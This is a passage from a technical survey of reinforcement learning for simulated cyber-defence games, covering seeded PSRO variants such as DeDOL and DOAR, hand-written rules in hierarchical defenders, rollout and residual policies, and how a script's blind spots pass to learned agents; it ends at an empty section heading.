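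*Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games* (Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik, 2026) compares the computation these steps require. Solving the restricted game takes milliseconds, and each best response takes one training run of limited length. But the number of pairings to simulate grows with the product of the two pool sizes. When each side has k policies, adding one more to each creates 2k + 1 new pairings, each of which needs many games. A script needs no training, but it still has to play every policy in the opponent's pool.

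Lanier and colleagues simulate only some of the pairings and train a model to predict the results of the rest. They favour simulating pairings whose predicted results are uncertain and that involve policies likely to be part of the equilibrium. They judge the resulting strategies by their *exploitability*, the most that either side could gain by switching to another strategy. When the three-gate process stops early, for example, the attacker could gain 2 − 0.75 = 1.25 points by switching to gate 2.

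In one artificial game, simulating an extra 5% of the pairings in each round led to an exploitability of 0.024, on a scale where 1 is the full range of payoffs. Simulating every pairing took 784 games instead of 256 and led to an exploitability of 0.036, which wasn't a statistically significant difference. In a second game, about dividing soldiers among battlefields, simulating fewer pairings led to higher exploitability (0.082 versus 0.045).

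The method also simulates some pairings at random, which Lanier and colleagues prove is necessary. Their model may identify policies by their actions in a sample of situations. A harmless attacker and a dangerous one can act identically in all of these but differently elsewhere. If the harmless one has already lost many games, the model will predict that the dangerous one will lose too, and a fixed rule that relies on the model's predictions may never test the dangerous one.

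### DeDOL: rangers and poachers

The clearest test of hand-built starting strategies is DeDOL, a version of PSRO that Wang, Shi and colleagues (2018) built to plan ranger patrols against poachers in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Green Security Games with Real-Time Information*. The ranger starts at a patrol post on a square grid, and the poacher starts at a random entry point with a few snares. Each turn, both players move one square or stay put, and the poacher may also set a snare. Snares are more likely to catch an animal in squares with more animals. The ranger gains points for removing snares and catching the poacher, and loses points when a snare catches an animal. The poacher's score is the negative of the ranger's. Both players leave footprints, but each sees only the other's prints in their current square.

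Wang and colleagues gave each side one hand-built strategy. The ranger's is *random sweeping*. She walks in a random direction to the edge of the map, then along the edge until she finds footprints, and follows them. If several trails meet, she picks one at random.

The poacher's strategy is a random walk with preferences. The probability that he makes move k, which is one of the four directions or staying put, is

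P(k) = exp(w_p S_k + w_i I_k + w_o O_k) / Σ over z of exp(w_p S_z + w_i I_z + w_o O_z)

where S_k is a snare's average chance of success in that direction. I_k is 1 if the ranger's footprints enter the square from that side and 0 otherwise, and O_k is the same for footprints that leave on that side. The three weights, w_p, w_i and w_o, set how much each factor matters. If w_i were −2, for instance, footprints coming in from the north would cut the odds of the poacher going north to about a seventh of what they would otherwise be. The poacher is also more likely to set a snare where it has a better chance of success. To choose the weights, the researchers showed domain experts how the poacher behaved under various settings and kept the one that the experts found most reasonable.

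DeDOL starts with these two strategies and trains new rangers and poachers using an improved form of deep Q-learning. Training one policy takes 300,000 games on the larger maps, so there is time for only a few rounds. Starting with an untrained network would waste some of those rounds, because it rarely plays sensibly, and the best response to a very weak opponent can itself be easy to beat.

Random sweeping also has weaknesses that a poacher can learn to exploit. When Wang and colleagues trained a poacher against a random-sweeping ranger, the poacher kept to the inner squares and left few footprints along the edge, where the ranger was looking. In one game, it doubled back and left a false trail, which the ranger followed. DeDOL adds such a poacher to the pool, so later rangers can train against it.

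DeDOL differs from plain PSRO in two other ways. First, it adds *exploration*. While one side trains, its opponent uses the equilibrium mixture in 85% of games and picks evenly from its whole pool in the other 15%. In a pool of five, a hand-built strategy with no place in the equilibrium would still appear in 3% of games. The learner therefore practises against more of the known strategies, though exploration adds no new ones. Second, DeDOL trains on several easier *local* games, each with a single entry point for the poacher, and combines the resulting policies into a starting pool for the full, or *global*, game.

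### What the hand-built strategies contributed

The table gives the ranger's best average score from any round of each method. On "random" maps, each square has a random animal density. On "Gaussian" maps, the animals gather along two mountain ranges that cross in the middle. "Unseeded" is plain PSRO starting from untrained networks, and the three DeDOL versions start from the hand-built strategies. CFR, or counterfactual regret minimisation, is a method known from computer poker. It works through the entire tree of possible games, which is too large on the bigger maps.

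| Map | Random sweeping | Unseeded | DeDOL, global only | DeDOL, local then global | DeDOL, local only | CFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 random | −0.04 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 1.01 |
| 3×3 Gaussian | −0.09 | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 1.05 |
| 5×5 random | −1.91 | −8.98 | −1.63 | −0.42 | −0.25 | – |
| 5×5 Gaussian | −1.16 | −9.09 | −0.43 | 0.60 | −2.41 | – |
| 7×7 random | −4.06 | −10.65 | −2.00 | −0.54 | −1.72 | – |
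| 7×7 Gaussian | −4.25 | −10.08 | −4.15 | −2.35 | −2.62 | – |

The global-only column gives the fairest comparison with unseeded PSRO, because neither method used local games. On the 7×7 Gaussian map, DeDOL scored −4.15 and unseeded PSRO scored −10.08. But the random sweeping script scored −4.25 without any training. Five days of training improved on that by 0.1, so nearly all of DeDOL's advantage was present before training began.

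The scores from individual rounds are even less encouraging. The starting pool scored −4.25, and the next four rounds scored −7.76, −4.15, −9.14 and −4.19. The solution to each restricted game accounts only for poachers already in the pool, so a new poacher may do very well against it. DeDOL reports the score of its best round and counts the starting pool as a round, so its published score could hardly have been worse than the script's.

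Training added more on some other maps. On the 7×7 random map, the global-only version scored −2.00, compared with −4.06 for the script. On the 3×3 maps, unseeded PSRO and global-only DeDOL both had time for 16 rounds, and PSRO easily overtook random sweeping and finished fairly close to DeDOL. The hand-built strategies helped most when there was little time to train replacements.

The policies from the local games were usually a better starting point than the scripts. On three of the four larger maps, the published local-then-global score is the score of the combined local policies before any global training. The single round of global training that followed made the result worse. The local policies had started from the hand-built strategies, so the experiment doesn't show how well the local policies would have done without that start.

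### Problems with the comparison

DeDOL also used exploration, so its lead over unseeded PSRO can't all be attributed to its starting strategies. On the 3×3 maps, Wang and colleagues tested global-only DeDOL with exploration switched off. It scored 0.60 on the random map and 0.12 on the Gaussian map, while unseeded PSRO scored 0.65 and 0.52. The hand-built strategies alone therefore gave no visible advantage on the 3×3 maps. They didn't repeat this test on the larger maps. Exploration can't explain why the untrained script beat unseeded PSRO on those larger maps, but it may explain some of the improvement from training.

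Four rounds are also far fewer than Wang and colleagues say it takes to approximate an equilibrium. Unseeded PSRO might catch up with more rounds, so the table doesn't show whether seeding gives a lasting advantage or only a head start, like the one teacher-guided learners had on CAGE 2.

The third problem is how the researchers measured the scores. On the 3×3 maps, they calculated the poacher's exact best response to each ranger. They couldn't do this on the larger maps, so they trained a new poacher against each ranger, for longer than in a normal round, and used its results. If the new poacher missed a good way past a patrol, as the attacker missed gate 2, that ranger's score is too high. The error may also differ between rangers. The table gives no margins of error, so the 0.1-point improvement on the 7×7 Gaussian map could easily be due to chance.

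### DOAR and larger networks

More recently, *CyGym* (Lanier and Vorobeychik, 2025) applied the same approach to computer networks with up to 10,000 devices. It introduced a simulator and a method called DOAR (Double Oracle with Actor Response Ascent). The main scenario imitates Volt Typhoon, a hacking campaign against critical infrastructure in the United States that American agencies attribute to China. The basic version has ten devices and lasts 30 turns.

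An action in CyGym can target any group of devices, so the number of possible actions is enormous. DOAR uses its critic to score the actions on one device at a time. For each device, it keeps the five best actions and draws one at random, favouring higher scores. It then merges the chosen actions into one. Lanier and Vorobeychik acknowledge that this can miss an attack that only works well when it hits two devices together. Such an attack would be a realistic equivalent of gate 2.

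The DOAR paper mentions that a pool can start from heuristic or random policies but doesn't specify which its own runs used. Its results label the random baseline "RandomInit", which may hint that the pools began with random policies. DOAR's results are therefore not evidence for hand-built starting strategies.

The DOAR paper includes one hand-written defence for comparison, which scans the network every 7 days and resets it every 30. Against DOAR's own defender, the DOAR attacker earned 1,328 points, compared with 1,085 for an attacker that chose actions at random. Against the hand-written schedule, the DOAR attacker earned 840 points and the random one earned 1,044. This shows that a learned attacker can do worse than a random one against a simple script. It isn't necessarily a failure of the method, because an equilibrium attack doesn't have to be the best reply to every weak defence.

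Adding the schedule to the defender's starting pool might not have helped. CyGym isn't zero-sum, so a defence that limits the attacker can still score badly for the defender. Against the DOAR attacker, the schedule scored −442 points for the defender, compared with −15 for the learned defence, probably because of the points lost on scans and resets. The schedule would probably have dropped out of the equilibrium, as "guard gate 1" did, and later attackers would then not have trained against it. DeDOL's exploration would have kept the schedule in a small share of the training games.

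The 2026 version, MetaDOAR, handles larger networks by considering only a few devices on each turn. A small network ranks them by how much they seem to matter, and DOAR then chooses an action for the highest-ranked ones. At the published settings, that means one device in a network of ten and four in a network of 10,000. Lanier and Vorobeychik prove a limit on how much a player can lose by ignoring the rest:

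loss ≤ Δ / (1 − γ)

Here Δ is the largest difference, in any state, between the value of the best action overall and that of the best action on the selected devices, and γ is the discount factor. With γ at 0.99, as in the paper's experiments, the limit is 100 times Δ. Δ is unknown in practice, and the proof assumes that the player always picks the best action on the selected devices.

MetaDOAR had the highest average score at every network size. With 10,000 devices it scored 0.010 per device, compared with 0.006 for DOAR, though each figure comes from only two runs. The score appears to be an average of the attacker's and the defender's payoffs, so it doesn't measure how well the defence would do against a better attacker. On a network of 1,000 devices, MetaDOAR's score levelled off after about three rounds, but this doesn't rule out a missed strategy, because the three-gate process also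 settles when the attacker never finds gate 2. The published settings include the number of rounds (10 to 15) but not the policies in the starting pool.

When Lanier and colleagues tested their method for simulating fewer pairings, they measured exploitability in CyGym only within a fixed pool of six attackers and six defenders, so an attack outside the pool couldn't affect the result. By that measure, the three-gate defence that never guards gate 2 would have an exploitability of zero.

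## Keeping hand-written rules in the deployed agent

Double oracle stops using a hand-written strategy once training produces enough better ones. Engineers can instead build hand-written rules into the finished agent, so that they affect its decisions for as long as it runs. This makes the agent's behaviour easier to predict, but training can't remove a bad rule.

### A rule that chooses among learned skills

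*Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Network Defense* (Singh, Rathbun and colleagues, 2024) splits the CAGE 4 defender's job between a master policy and several sub-policies. On each turn the master picks a kind of task, and the sub-policy for that task picks the exact action and machine. The master therefore chooses between only two or three options, instead of the 92 to 242 actions available to each CAGE 4 agent.

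In H-MARL Expert, the master is a hand-written rule that calls the Recover sub-policy if there is an indicator of compromise and Investigate otherwise. An indicator of compromise is firm evidence of an intruder, such as a malicious file or a connection to a decoy. CybORG's own observation doesn't track these indicators, so the researchers wrote code that tracks them and stores each alert until the agent has dealt with it. The extra inputs also help an ordinary PPO defender, which has no master. Storing alerts raised its reward by 12%, adding malicious files raised it by another 42%, and adding decoy connections raised it by another 11%.

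PPO trains the sub-policies while the rule decides which of them acts. Singh and colleagues made a second version, H-MARL Meta, by freezing these sub-policies and training a new master to replace the rule. In H-MARL Collective, the master and the sub-policies learn together from scratch. The table gives average scores over 100 games. Every defender in it has the extra inputs, and "Plain PPO" has no master.

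| Defender | Default attacker | Stealthy | Aggressive | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H-MARL Expert (rule as master) | −129.5 | −99.5 | −118.2 | −173.2 |
| H-MARL Meta (learned master) | −181.6 | −184.8 | −207.7 | −278.8 |
| H-MARL Collective (all learned together) | −237.6 | −204.2 | −282.5 | −350.2 |
| Plain PPO | −179.8 | −165.8 | −227.9 | −247.2 |

All four attackers run the same finite-state script with different probabilities. The default attacker uses both quick scans, which raise an alert 75% of the time, and slow scans, which raise one 25% of the time. The Aggressive attacker uses only quick scans, and the Stealthy attacker uses only slow ones. The Impact attacker concentrates on stopping the critical operational service.

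The hand-written master performed best against every attacker. It led the learned master by 52 points against the default attacker, and the standard error of that difference is about 8 points. Chance variation across the 100 games can't explain a lead that large, but some of it might come from luck in training, since KEEP's score varied by 127 points when Rice and colleagues retrained it with different random seeds.

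The learned master chose between the same two frozen sub-policies and had access to the same indicators, so it could have learned the expert rule. PPO failed to find it, even though the rule fits in one sentence. An obvious next experiment is to clone the rule into the master network and see whether PPO improves on it, but Singh and colleagues don't report one.

The learned master reportedly converged three to five times faster than plain PPO, but that figure excludes the training of the sub-policies, which had already converged under the expert rule. H-MARL Meta therefore needed all of H-MARL Expert's training plus the training of its master, and it ended with a lower score.

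The scores against the other three attackers probably don't show how one trained defender handles a new attacker. Singh and colleagues say the −184.8 against Stealthy came from training from scratch, which suggests that they trained new sub-policies for each attacker. In a separate test, they took sub-policies trained against Aggressive, adjusted them briefly for a new attacker and trained a new master on top. This scored −162.5 against Stealthy and −265.0 against Impact, slightly better than training from scratch. Investigate needed the adjustment because each attacker causes a different pattern of alerts, while Recover worked unchanged because it responds to clear evidence, which looks much the same whichever attacker left it. The expert rule depends on the same evidence, so these tests provide little information about an attacker that leaves none.

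The rule also made the defender more selective. 73% of H-MARL Expert's recoveries were on machines that the attacker held, compared with 61% for the learned master and 27% for plain PPO. But machines stayed compromised for 45 turns on average, probably because the rule can't call Recover until an investigation or a decoy has produced an indicator. H-MARL Collective cleaned machines faster, in 36 turns, and kept more of the network free of intruders. But it wasted 63% of its recoveries on clean machines and had the second-worst score against the default attacker, ahead of only a PPO team with a shared critic.

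### A rule with a guessed number in it

CAGE 4 defenders can also block traffic between zones, which contains an intruder but stops staff from working. Singh and colleagues trained a third sub-policy, Control Traffic, for this. They had no clear rule for when to call it, so the master called Recover when indicators were present and otherwise chose at random, calling Investigate 75% of the time and Control Traffic 25%. With this rule, the defender's performance became unstable, while a learned master quickly settled at a better score.

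They then removed the penalty applied when staff couldn't reach a service and switched to an attacker that scans other zones more often. Blocking was now more useful and no longer penalized, and the defenders blocked four times as often. The random rule became stable again and did about as well as the learned master.

Singh and colleagues take the first result as evidence that the master should learn. It is at least evidence that 25% was a poor choice under the normal rewards. A better rule might have existed. The observation already includes the connections that the current mission phase restricts, so the master could have called Control Traffic only when one of those was open. The researchers left other rules for future work.

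A selector can also divide the work by attacker instead of by task, as the rule that distinguishes Meander from B_line does. Several CAGE 2 entries that Kiely and colleagues describe work this way, as does the controller that Foley and Highnam built for the first challenge. Such a selector has no right choice when it meets an attacker that none of its specialists trained against, whereas a selector that checks for a malicious file can still make that check when the attacker is new. An attacker could also try to trigger the wrong choice.

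### Rollout: trying each action in a simulator first

In rollout, the hand-written rules serve as a *base policy*, and the agent uses a simulator to look for something better on every turn.

```
For each available action a:
    Simulate many games from the current situation. In each one,
        take a first and then follow the base policy.
    Average the total cost of these games.
Take the action with the lowest average cost.
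After the real turn, start again from the new situation.
```

When the agent can see only part of the state, each simulated game starts from a possible state, drawn according to how likely it is given the alerts so far. These probabilities together are called a *belief*.

Suppose a machine raises an alert that is real with probability 0.2. Restoring the machine costs 1, and ignoring a real intrusion costs 10. Analysing the machine costs 0.2 and always gives the right answer. The base policy restores any machine whose latest report is bad, so it would restore this one immediately. It never orders an analysis, but if one came back clean, it would leave the machine alone. An ignored alert disappears. The expected costs are

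restore: 1
ignore: 0.2 × 10 = 2
analyse: 0.2 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.4

Rollout therefore analyses the machine, an action that the always-restore rule never takes.

Hammar, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Network Security Policies via Belief Aggregation and Rollout*, state the property that makes this attractive. If the cost estimates are exact, then for every belief b

J_rollout(b) ≤ J_base(b)

where J is the expected total cost, with later costs counting for less. The base policy's own action is always among the options, so choosing the cheapest option on this turn and following the base policy afterwards can't cost more than following the base policy throughout. The same is true on the next turn and on every turn after it. The argument applies equally to hand-written and computed base policies, provided that any memory the script keeps counts as part of the situation.

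The property says nothing about how close rollout comes to the best possible policy. Hammar and colleagues give a separate limit on that distance:

distance from the best cost ≤ [2α^ℓ / (1 − α)] × error

Here α is the discount factor, ℓ is the number of turns over which rollout tries every action, and the error is the largest gap between the estimated cost of the base policy and the best possible cost. With α = 0.99 and ℓ = 1, the limit is 198 times the error, which is too loose to be very useful.

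### Experiments with a computed base policy

Hammar and colleagues computed their base policy instead of writing it by hand. They grouped similar states together and used dynamic programming to find the action for each group that minimizes total cost, including future costs. People still chose how to group the states. In one experiment, they compared grouping servers by network zone with groups that a neural network had derived from the simulated costs of a hand-written rule, "restore a server when the probability of compromise exceeds 0.7". Grouping by zone led to lower costs on the larger systems.

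The rollout tests used a real installation of eight virtual servers attacked with known exploits. Each turn lasted 30 seconds. In one version of the test, background programs started after 200 turns and changed the pattern of alerts. Both rollout versions in the table simulate the base policy for 20 turns.

| Defender | Cost, stable system | Cost, changed alerts | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
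| Restore every fifth turn | 168.1 | 168.1 | 0.01 |
| Computed base policy | 106.0 | 114.5 | 0.01 |
| Rollout, every action on 1 turn | 23.4 | 23.6 | 7.45 |
| Rollout, every action on 2 turns | 20.1 | 20.9 | 19.31 |
| PPO | 19.7 | 49.7 | 0.01 |

Rollout removed about four-fifths of the base policy's cost. On the stable system, PPO did equally well on average, but its results varied much more. After the alert pattern changed, PPO needed over 30 minutes of retraining, while rollout adapted in 19 seconds, not counting the time needed to update the simulator with the new pattern. The original simulator was based on measurements from 24,386 turns, or about eight and a half days.

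The fixed schedule, the only hand-written policy in the comparison, did worst, and the researchers didn't try rollout from it. Their simulations stopped after 20 turns and used the base policy's precomputed estimate for all later costs. A script wouldn't come with such an estimate, so engineers would have to simulate each game to its end or train a critic on the script's games.

On CAGE 2, the base policy lost 15.2 points per 100-turn game against B_line, and the versions of rollout lost between 13.2 and 13.3. Cardiff, a defender trained by deep reinforcement learning, did about as well. PPO lost 280 points in this experiment, but the organisers' own PPO defender lost about 30 in the same kind of game, so the comparison with PPO means little. Rollout made a bigger difference when the decoys stopped working after turn 20. The base policy then lost 61.7 points, Cardiff about 57, and the best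 version of rollout 37.9. Rollout seems to help most when the base policy no longer suits the network. It might therefore help when a set of hand-written rules is out of date, but nobody has shown this yet.

A good base policy also appears to shorten the time needed for each decision. C-POMCP, a tree search designed for CAGE 2, used a random base policy and matched rollout's score on the unchanged network, but it took about five seconds per decision, compared with a hundredth of a second for the fastest version of rollout.

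### Where rollout goes wrong

Rollout can miss a plan that departs from the rules more than once. Suppose the base policy in the earlier example still restores the machine because of the original alert, whatever the analysis finds. Analysing first then has a total cost of 1.2 in the simulation, so rollout restores immediately, at a cost of 1. A better plan, with a cost of 0.4, is to analyse the machine and then break the rules again by leaving it alone if it is clean. Rollout finds this plan only if it tries every action on two turns instead of one. On CAGE 2, that means trying 21,025 pairs of actions, and each further turn multiplies the number of combinations by 145.

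The improvement property also requires exact estimates, which are hard to get when the main danger is rare. If rollout simulates only five games per action, there is a 33% chance that none includes an intruder. Ignoring the alert then appears harmless, so rollout selects that action. With 20 games, the chance falls to about 1%.

The property guarantees an improvement only on the simulated network, so more games don't help if the simulator is wrong. Suppose the alert is real 20% of the time, but only 1% of the time in the simulator. The simulated expected loss is then 0.1 for ignoring the alert and 0.21 for analysing it, so rollout ignores it. The true expected loss from ignoring it is 2, twice that of the always-restore rule.

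Some recent systems check their plans on a *digital twin*, an isolated copy of the affected system. In *Agentic Incident Response through Digital Twin-Enhanced Multiscale Planning* (2026), the twin supplies information for the simulator and runs candidate recovery actions before anyone uses them on the real system. *Hierarchical Agentic Incident Response with Digital-Twin-Validated Attack Inference* (2026) also describes replaying an attack in the twin to correct the response system's estimate of how far the intruder has got. Testing in a twin can show that a recovery command fails, but not what the attacker will do next.

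The 2025 rollout method assumes that the attacker's strategy is fixed. In *Automated Security Response through Online Learning with Adaptive Conjectures*, Hammar, Li and colleagues (2024) let each player revise its model of the game as evidence arrives and plan by rollout with the latest version. They prove that these models converge to the best fit among the candidates, but that fit may still be poor if none of the candidates resembles the real attacker.

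### Residual policies

A *residual policy* adds a learned correction to the output of the rules. Silver, Allen and colleagues (2018), in *Residual Policy Learning*, write it as

π_θ(s) = π(s) + f_θ(s)

where π(s) is the action from the original policy in state s, and f_θ(s) is the correction from a neural network with weights θ. Training changes only the network, so the original policy can be any script. Silver and colleagues set the network's last layer to zero at the start, which means that the combined policy begins by doing exactly what the script does. They also train the critic first, the same precaution as for a cloned defender.

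The experiments use simulated robot arms. In one, a hand-written script pushed a block to a target but sent it off the table when the block was more slippery than the script's designers expected. After a million simulated steps, the learned correction fixed this. A learner without the script, given the same number of steps, never touched the block.

No published study appears to apply residual policies to cyber defence. *Res-HIL*'s survey of the method covers only robotics, and the nearest application to networks is probably *Model Based Residual Policy Learning with Applications to Antenna Control* (2022), which concerns telecoms equipment. One likely reason for the lack of studies is that the method adds actions together. A robot can move its arm two centimetres further than its script specifies, but adding an amount to a discrete action such as Restore is meaningless. *Residual Policy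 Learning for Shared Autonomy* (2020) accordingly specifies a learning algorithm that can handle continuous actions.

Engineers could get around this by applying the correction to a number inside a rule. Given the rule "restore a server when the probability of compromise exceeds 0.7", a network could lower the threshold to 0.5 for an important server. Engineers could also add corrections to the scores from which a policy calculates its action probabilities. With 145 actions, a score of 7.17 for the rule's choice and zero for every other action gives the rule's choice a probability of 90%. The network could then raise or lower each score.

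The rules would have less control over the agent if the network were allowed to make larger corrections. *Res-HIL* (2026) mentions a robotics method, Policy Decorator, that limits the size of the correction. If the network could change each score by at most 3, the rule's choice would always remain more likely than any other single action, even when that choice was bad. With a limit of 4, the network could make another action more likely. Even without a limit, the learner is more likely to find small changes than completely different tactics, because it starts by exploring close to what the script does.

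### Which rules to make permanent

A permanent rule gives operators a guarantee they can check. H-MARL Expert will never call Recover in an area without indicators of compromise, however its sub-policies turn out. But the rule controls only which kind of task the agent chooses, so the sub-policy may still recover the wrong machine. The rule also prevents the agent from calling Recover against an intruder who leaves no indicators, and further training cannot change that.

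With rollout, operators can't predict the action from the rules alone, but they can inspect the simulated cost of each alternative. They can also forbid an action by removing it from the list of alternatives. The improvement property still holds as long as the list includes every action the base policy might take.

Hammar (2024), in *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems*, objects to rule-based response systems because experts have to configure the rules, which is slow and prone to error. The objection is strongest when the rules are permanent, since no later stage of training will correct a mistake. Operators can still edit a rule by hand, but the learned parts of the agent were trained with the old version. If a team changed H-MARL Expert to call Recover after two ordinary alerts, the Recover sub-policy would face situations that never came up in its training. Such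 a change isn't always harmful. In *Grasp and Motion Planning for Dexterous Manipulation for the Real Robot Challenge* (2021), learned corrections still helped a robot after its original controllers had changed, which surprised the researchers.

The safest rules to make permanent are those based on facts about the system. For example, Singh and colleagues block every order except Sleep while an earlier action is still running. A defender gains nothing by breaking this rule and can lose points, as happened with KEEP's dropped Restores. The 25% share for Control Traffic should have been open to training, because it was a guess about a trade-off and the right value depended on the rewards and the attacker. The rule "Recover whenever there is an indicator" is harder to classify. A team can train a master to replace it, as Singh and colleagues did, and keep the rule if the learned master does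 worse.

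## How the hand-built agent's blind spots pass to the learner

Operators can read a permanent rule to see how it limits an agent. But a learner that started from a script can keep the script's blind spots even after engineers remove every rule, because the script influenced what the learner practised. These blind spots come in four kinds, some of which are easier to correct with further training than others.

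### Four kinds of blind spot

Some *states may never be reached by the script*. Suppose a script always restores a server on the turn after an intruder takes it, so the intruder never holds two servers at once. The script may have a good rule for choosing which of two servers to restore first, but its log contains no examples of that rule, so a clone won't learn it. DAgger can fill this gap because it queries the script for actions in states that only the learner reaches.

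DAgger can't help with actions the script never takes, because all its labels come from the same script. The six-rule defender described earlier puts decoys only on servers. CAGE 2 has nine other machines and eight kinds of decoy, so the script never takes at least 72 of the 145 possible actions. A clone gives those actions almost no probability, even in states it visits often.

The script may also *ignore some inputs*. The CAGE 2 observation shows whether the latest suspicious activity on a machine was a scan or a break-in, but the six rules treat both as alerts. Cloning therefore trains the network to respond to both the same way, and the learner has to learn the difference from the reward. If engineers leave the distinction out of the learner's observation because the script didn't need it, the learner can't learn it at all.

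Some events are invisible to both the script and the learner. Bates and colleagues point out that an intruder can take over a machine and lose it again within one turn of the simulator, leaving no trace in the observation or the reward. They therefore scored defenders on the number of compromised machines during the turn or at its end, whichever was larger. A learner could earn more reward than the script and still allow these brief intrusions just as often.

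The last kind of blind spot is an *assumption about the opponent*. A rule that removes an intruder before it gains root access assumes that the defender gets a turn between the break-in and that step. Bates and colleagues also trained defenders with a randomised order of play, in which the attacker sometimes moved twice in a row, so such a rule could act too late. *SoK* (McFadden, Foley and colleagues, 2026), a review of 66 studies of deep reinforcement learning in security, notes that real attackers may hold stolen credentials that the defender can't observe. A script that treats every restored machine as clean would overlook an intruder who logs back in with a stolen password. If the training attacker never does this, nothing in training rewards the learner for guarding against it, even after the script is withdrawn.

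### Why a good action may never catch on

Reinforcement learning can correct a blind spot only if the learner gets evidence about it. This is easy to calculate for the simplest kind of policy, which stores a score θ(s, a) for every action a in every state s. A *softmax* turns each state's scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by their sum.

*On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) gives the rate at which the expected return V changes with each score:

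∂V/∂θ(s, a) = [1 / (1 − γ)] × d(s) × π(a|s) × A(s, a)

Here d(s) is the share of time the learner spends in state s, with later turns weighted less, γ is the discount factor, and A(s, a) is the advantage of action a in that state. Training changes each score in proportion to this product, so the change is small if any factor is small. In the table, the action's advantage is 20 points in every row.

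| Situation | d(s) | π(a\|s) | d × π × A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state, common action | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Common state, action the script never took | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Rare state, common action | 0.0001 | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| Rare state, action the script never took | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.000002 |

The action is equally valuable in all four rows, but the push towards it is 500,000 times weaker in the last row than in the first.

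The factor π(a|s) comes from how seldom the learner tries the action. The signal is strong when it does, but in the last row this happens only about once in 10 million turns. PPO also limits how much the learner can gain from one success. If each update raises the probability by 20%, the action needs about 34 updates to go from 0.001 to 0.5, and the learner has to try it again for most of them. In the meantime, updates from other turns may lower the action's probability.

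In theory, the learner can still recover. A softmax never reduces a probability to exactly zero, and *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* proves that training eventually finds the best policy if the gradients are exact, the steps are small enough and episodes have some chance of starting in every state. The paper also conjectures that training time can grow exponentially with the number of states. CAGE 2 doesn't meet the last condition, because every game starts from the same position, and the paper leaves open whether the result holds without that condition.

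This makes a flat training curve hard to interpret. The gradient is small both when a policy is nearly optimal and when it rarely visits the states where it could do better. The paper illustrates the second case with a long chain of states that has a reward only at the far end. If the learner gives the right action a probability below 1/4 in every state, the gradient shrinks exponentially with the length of the chain, even though the policy is far from optimal. Algorithms that seek out unfamiliar states can solve the same chain in a reasonable time, so the difficulty comes from following the gradient.

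The formula doesn't describe a neural network exactly, because the network uses the same weights in many states. What it learns about decoys on one server may carry over to a server it has rarely defended. Behavior learned from the script can also carry over to states where it does harm.

### What the distribution-mismatch coefficient bounds

The *distribution-mismatch coefficient* measures how well training covers the states that matter:

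M = max over s of [ d*(s) / μ(s) ]

where d*(s) is the share of its time that the best policy spends in state s, and μ(s) is the probability that a training episode starts there. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, used a ratio of this kind to analyse conservative policy iteration, a method that changes the policy only slightly in each round. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* builds on their approach to prove that

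V* − V ≤ [1 / (1 − γ)] × M × G

V* is the best possible return and V is the current policy's return. G is the largest improvement the gradient predicts from switching to any other policy, with episode starts drawn from μ. The coefficient therefore helps bound how far a policy's return can fall below the best possible when the gradient predicts little improvement.

A tighter version of the bound replaces μ(s) with d(s), the learner's share of time in state s, and drops the factor 1/(1 − γ). Suppose the best defender spends 5% of its time with decoys on every server, while a learner cloned from a script spends 0.01%. If no other state has a larger ratio, M is 500. Even if G is 0.1 points, the learner could be up to 50 points worse than the best defender. If the learner never reaches that state, M is infinite and the bound is useless. The theorem on jump-start training has a similar condition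 that uses the guide's visits instead of the learner's.

Starting episodes in more states would lower the coefficient M, but only to a limited extent. *On the Convergence Rates of Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) notes that if training starts equally often in every state, M can't exceed the number of states. This bound helps little in CAGE 2, where the number of possible states is enormous.

The coefficient accounts for unvisited states but not untried actions. G includes improvements from actions the learner almost never takes, while the softmax gradient multiplies those improvements by π(a|s). A cloned policy can therefore have a gradient close to zero while G is still large, so a small gradient doesn't prove that the bound is tight.

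Partial observation makes the comparison even harder. *Policy Gradient in Partially Observable Environments* (2018) compares the probabilities of whole episodes instead of single states. Suppose a good defender takes a certain action with probability 0.9 and the learner takes it with probability 0.1. If an episode needs three such actions and the two policies otherwise behave alike, the good defender is 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 times as likely to produce that episode.

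### A repair that takes three actions

The same multiplication makes some repairs almost impossible to find by chance. Suppose an intruder keeps returning to a server through a workstation that raises no alerts. The only lasting repair is to analyse the workstation, remove the intruder and set up a particular decoy there, in that order on consecutive turns. Taking only one or two of these actions gains nothing. A Restore-only script would keep restoring the server. A fairly loose clone of it might restore the server with probability 0.856 and give each of the other 144 actions a probability of 0.001.

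| Policy | Chance of each correct action | Chance of all three | Average number of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform over 145 actions | 0.0069 | 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 million |
| Clone | 0.001 | 10⁻⁹ | 1 billion |
| Clone with 10% uniform noise | 0.0016 | 4 × 10⁻⁹ | 250 million |

For the third row, the chance of each correct action is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 1/145, or about 0.0016, and the cube of that is about 4 × 10⁻⁹. The noise makes the repair four times as likely as with the clone alone, but a policy that acts at random is still about 80 times as likely to make it.

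Bates and colleagues trained their CAGE 2 defenders for 2.5 million turns, or 25,000 games of 100 turns. With one attempt per game, the uniform policy would have a 0.8% chance of finding the repair at least once. The clone's chance would be 0.0025%, and the noise would raise it to 0.01%. A stricter clone that gave the script's action a probability of 0.999 and divided the rest equally would do far worse, with a chance of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ per attempt.

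The clone may still be a better starting point than a random policy. A random defender may lose the network long before it can try the repair. The clone may reach the right situation for the repair in every game, though it is less likely to try new actions there.

The chance also depends on how engineers add the noise. The calculation assumes that the learner decides separately on each turn whether to act at random. If it instead acted at random on all three turns in 10% of attempts, the chance would be about 3.4 × 10⁻⁸, eight times higher for the same amount of noise.

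Feedback after each step would help much more. If analysing the workstation immediately improved the reward, the learner would discover this after about 1,000 attempts and could take that action more often before looking for the next one. In the best case, it might find all three actions within a few thousand attempts instead of a billion. A potential-based bonus could provide this feedback, but only if its designers already knew that the workstation mattered.

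### Learners that surpass a poor teacher

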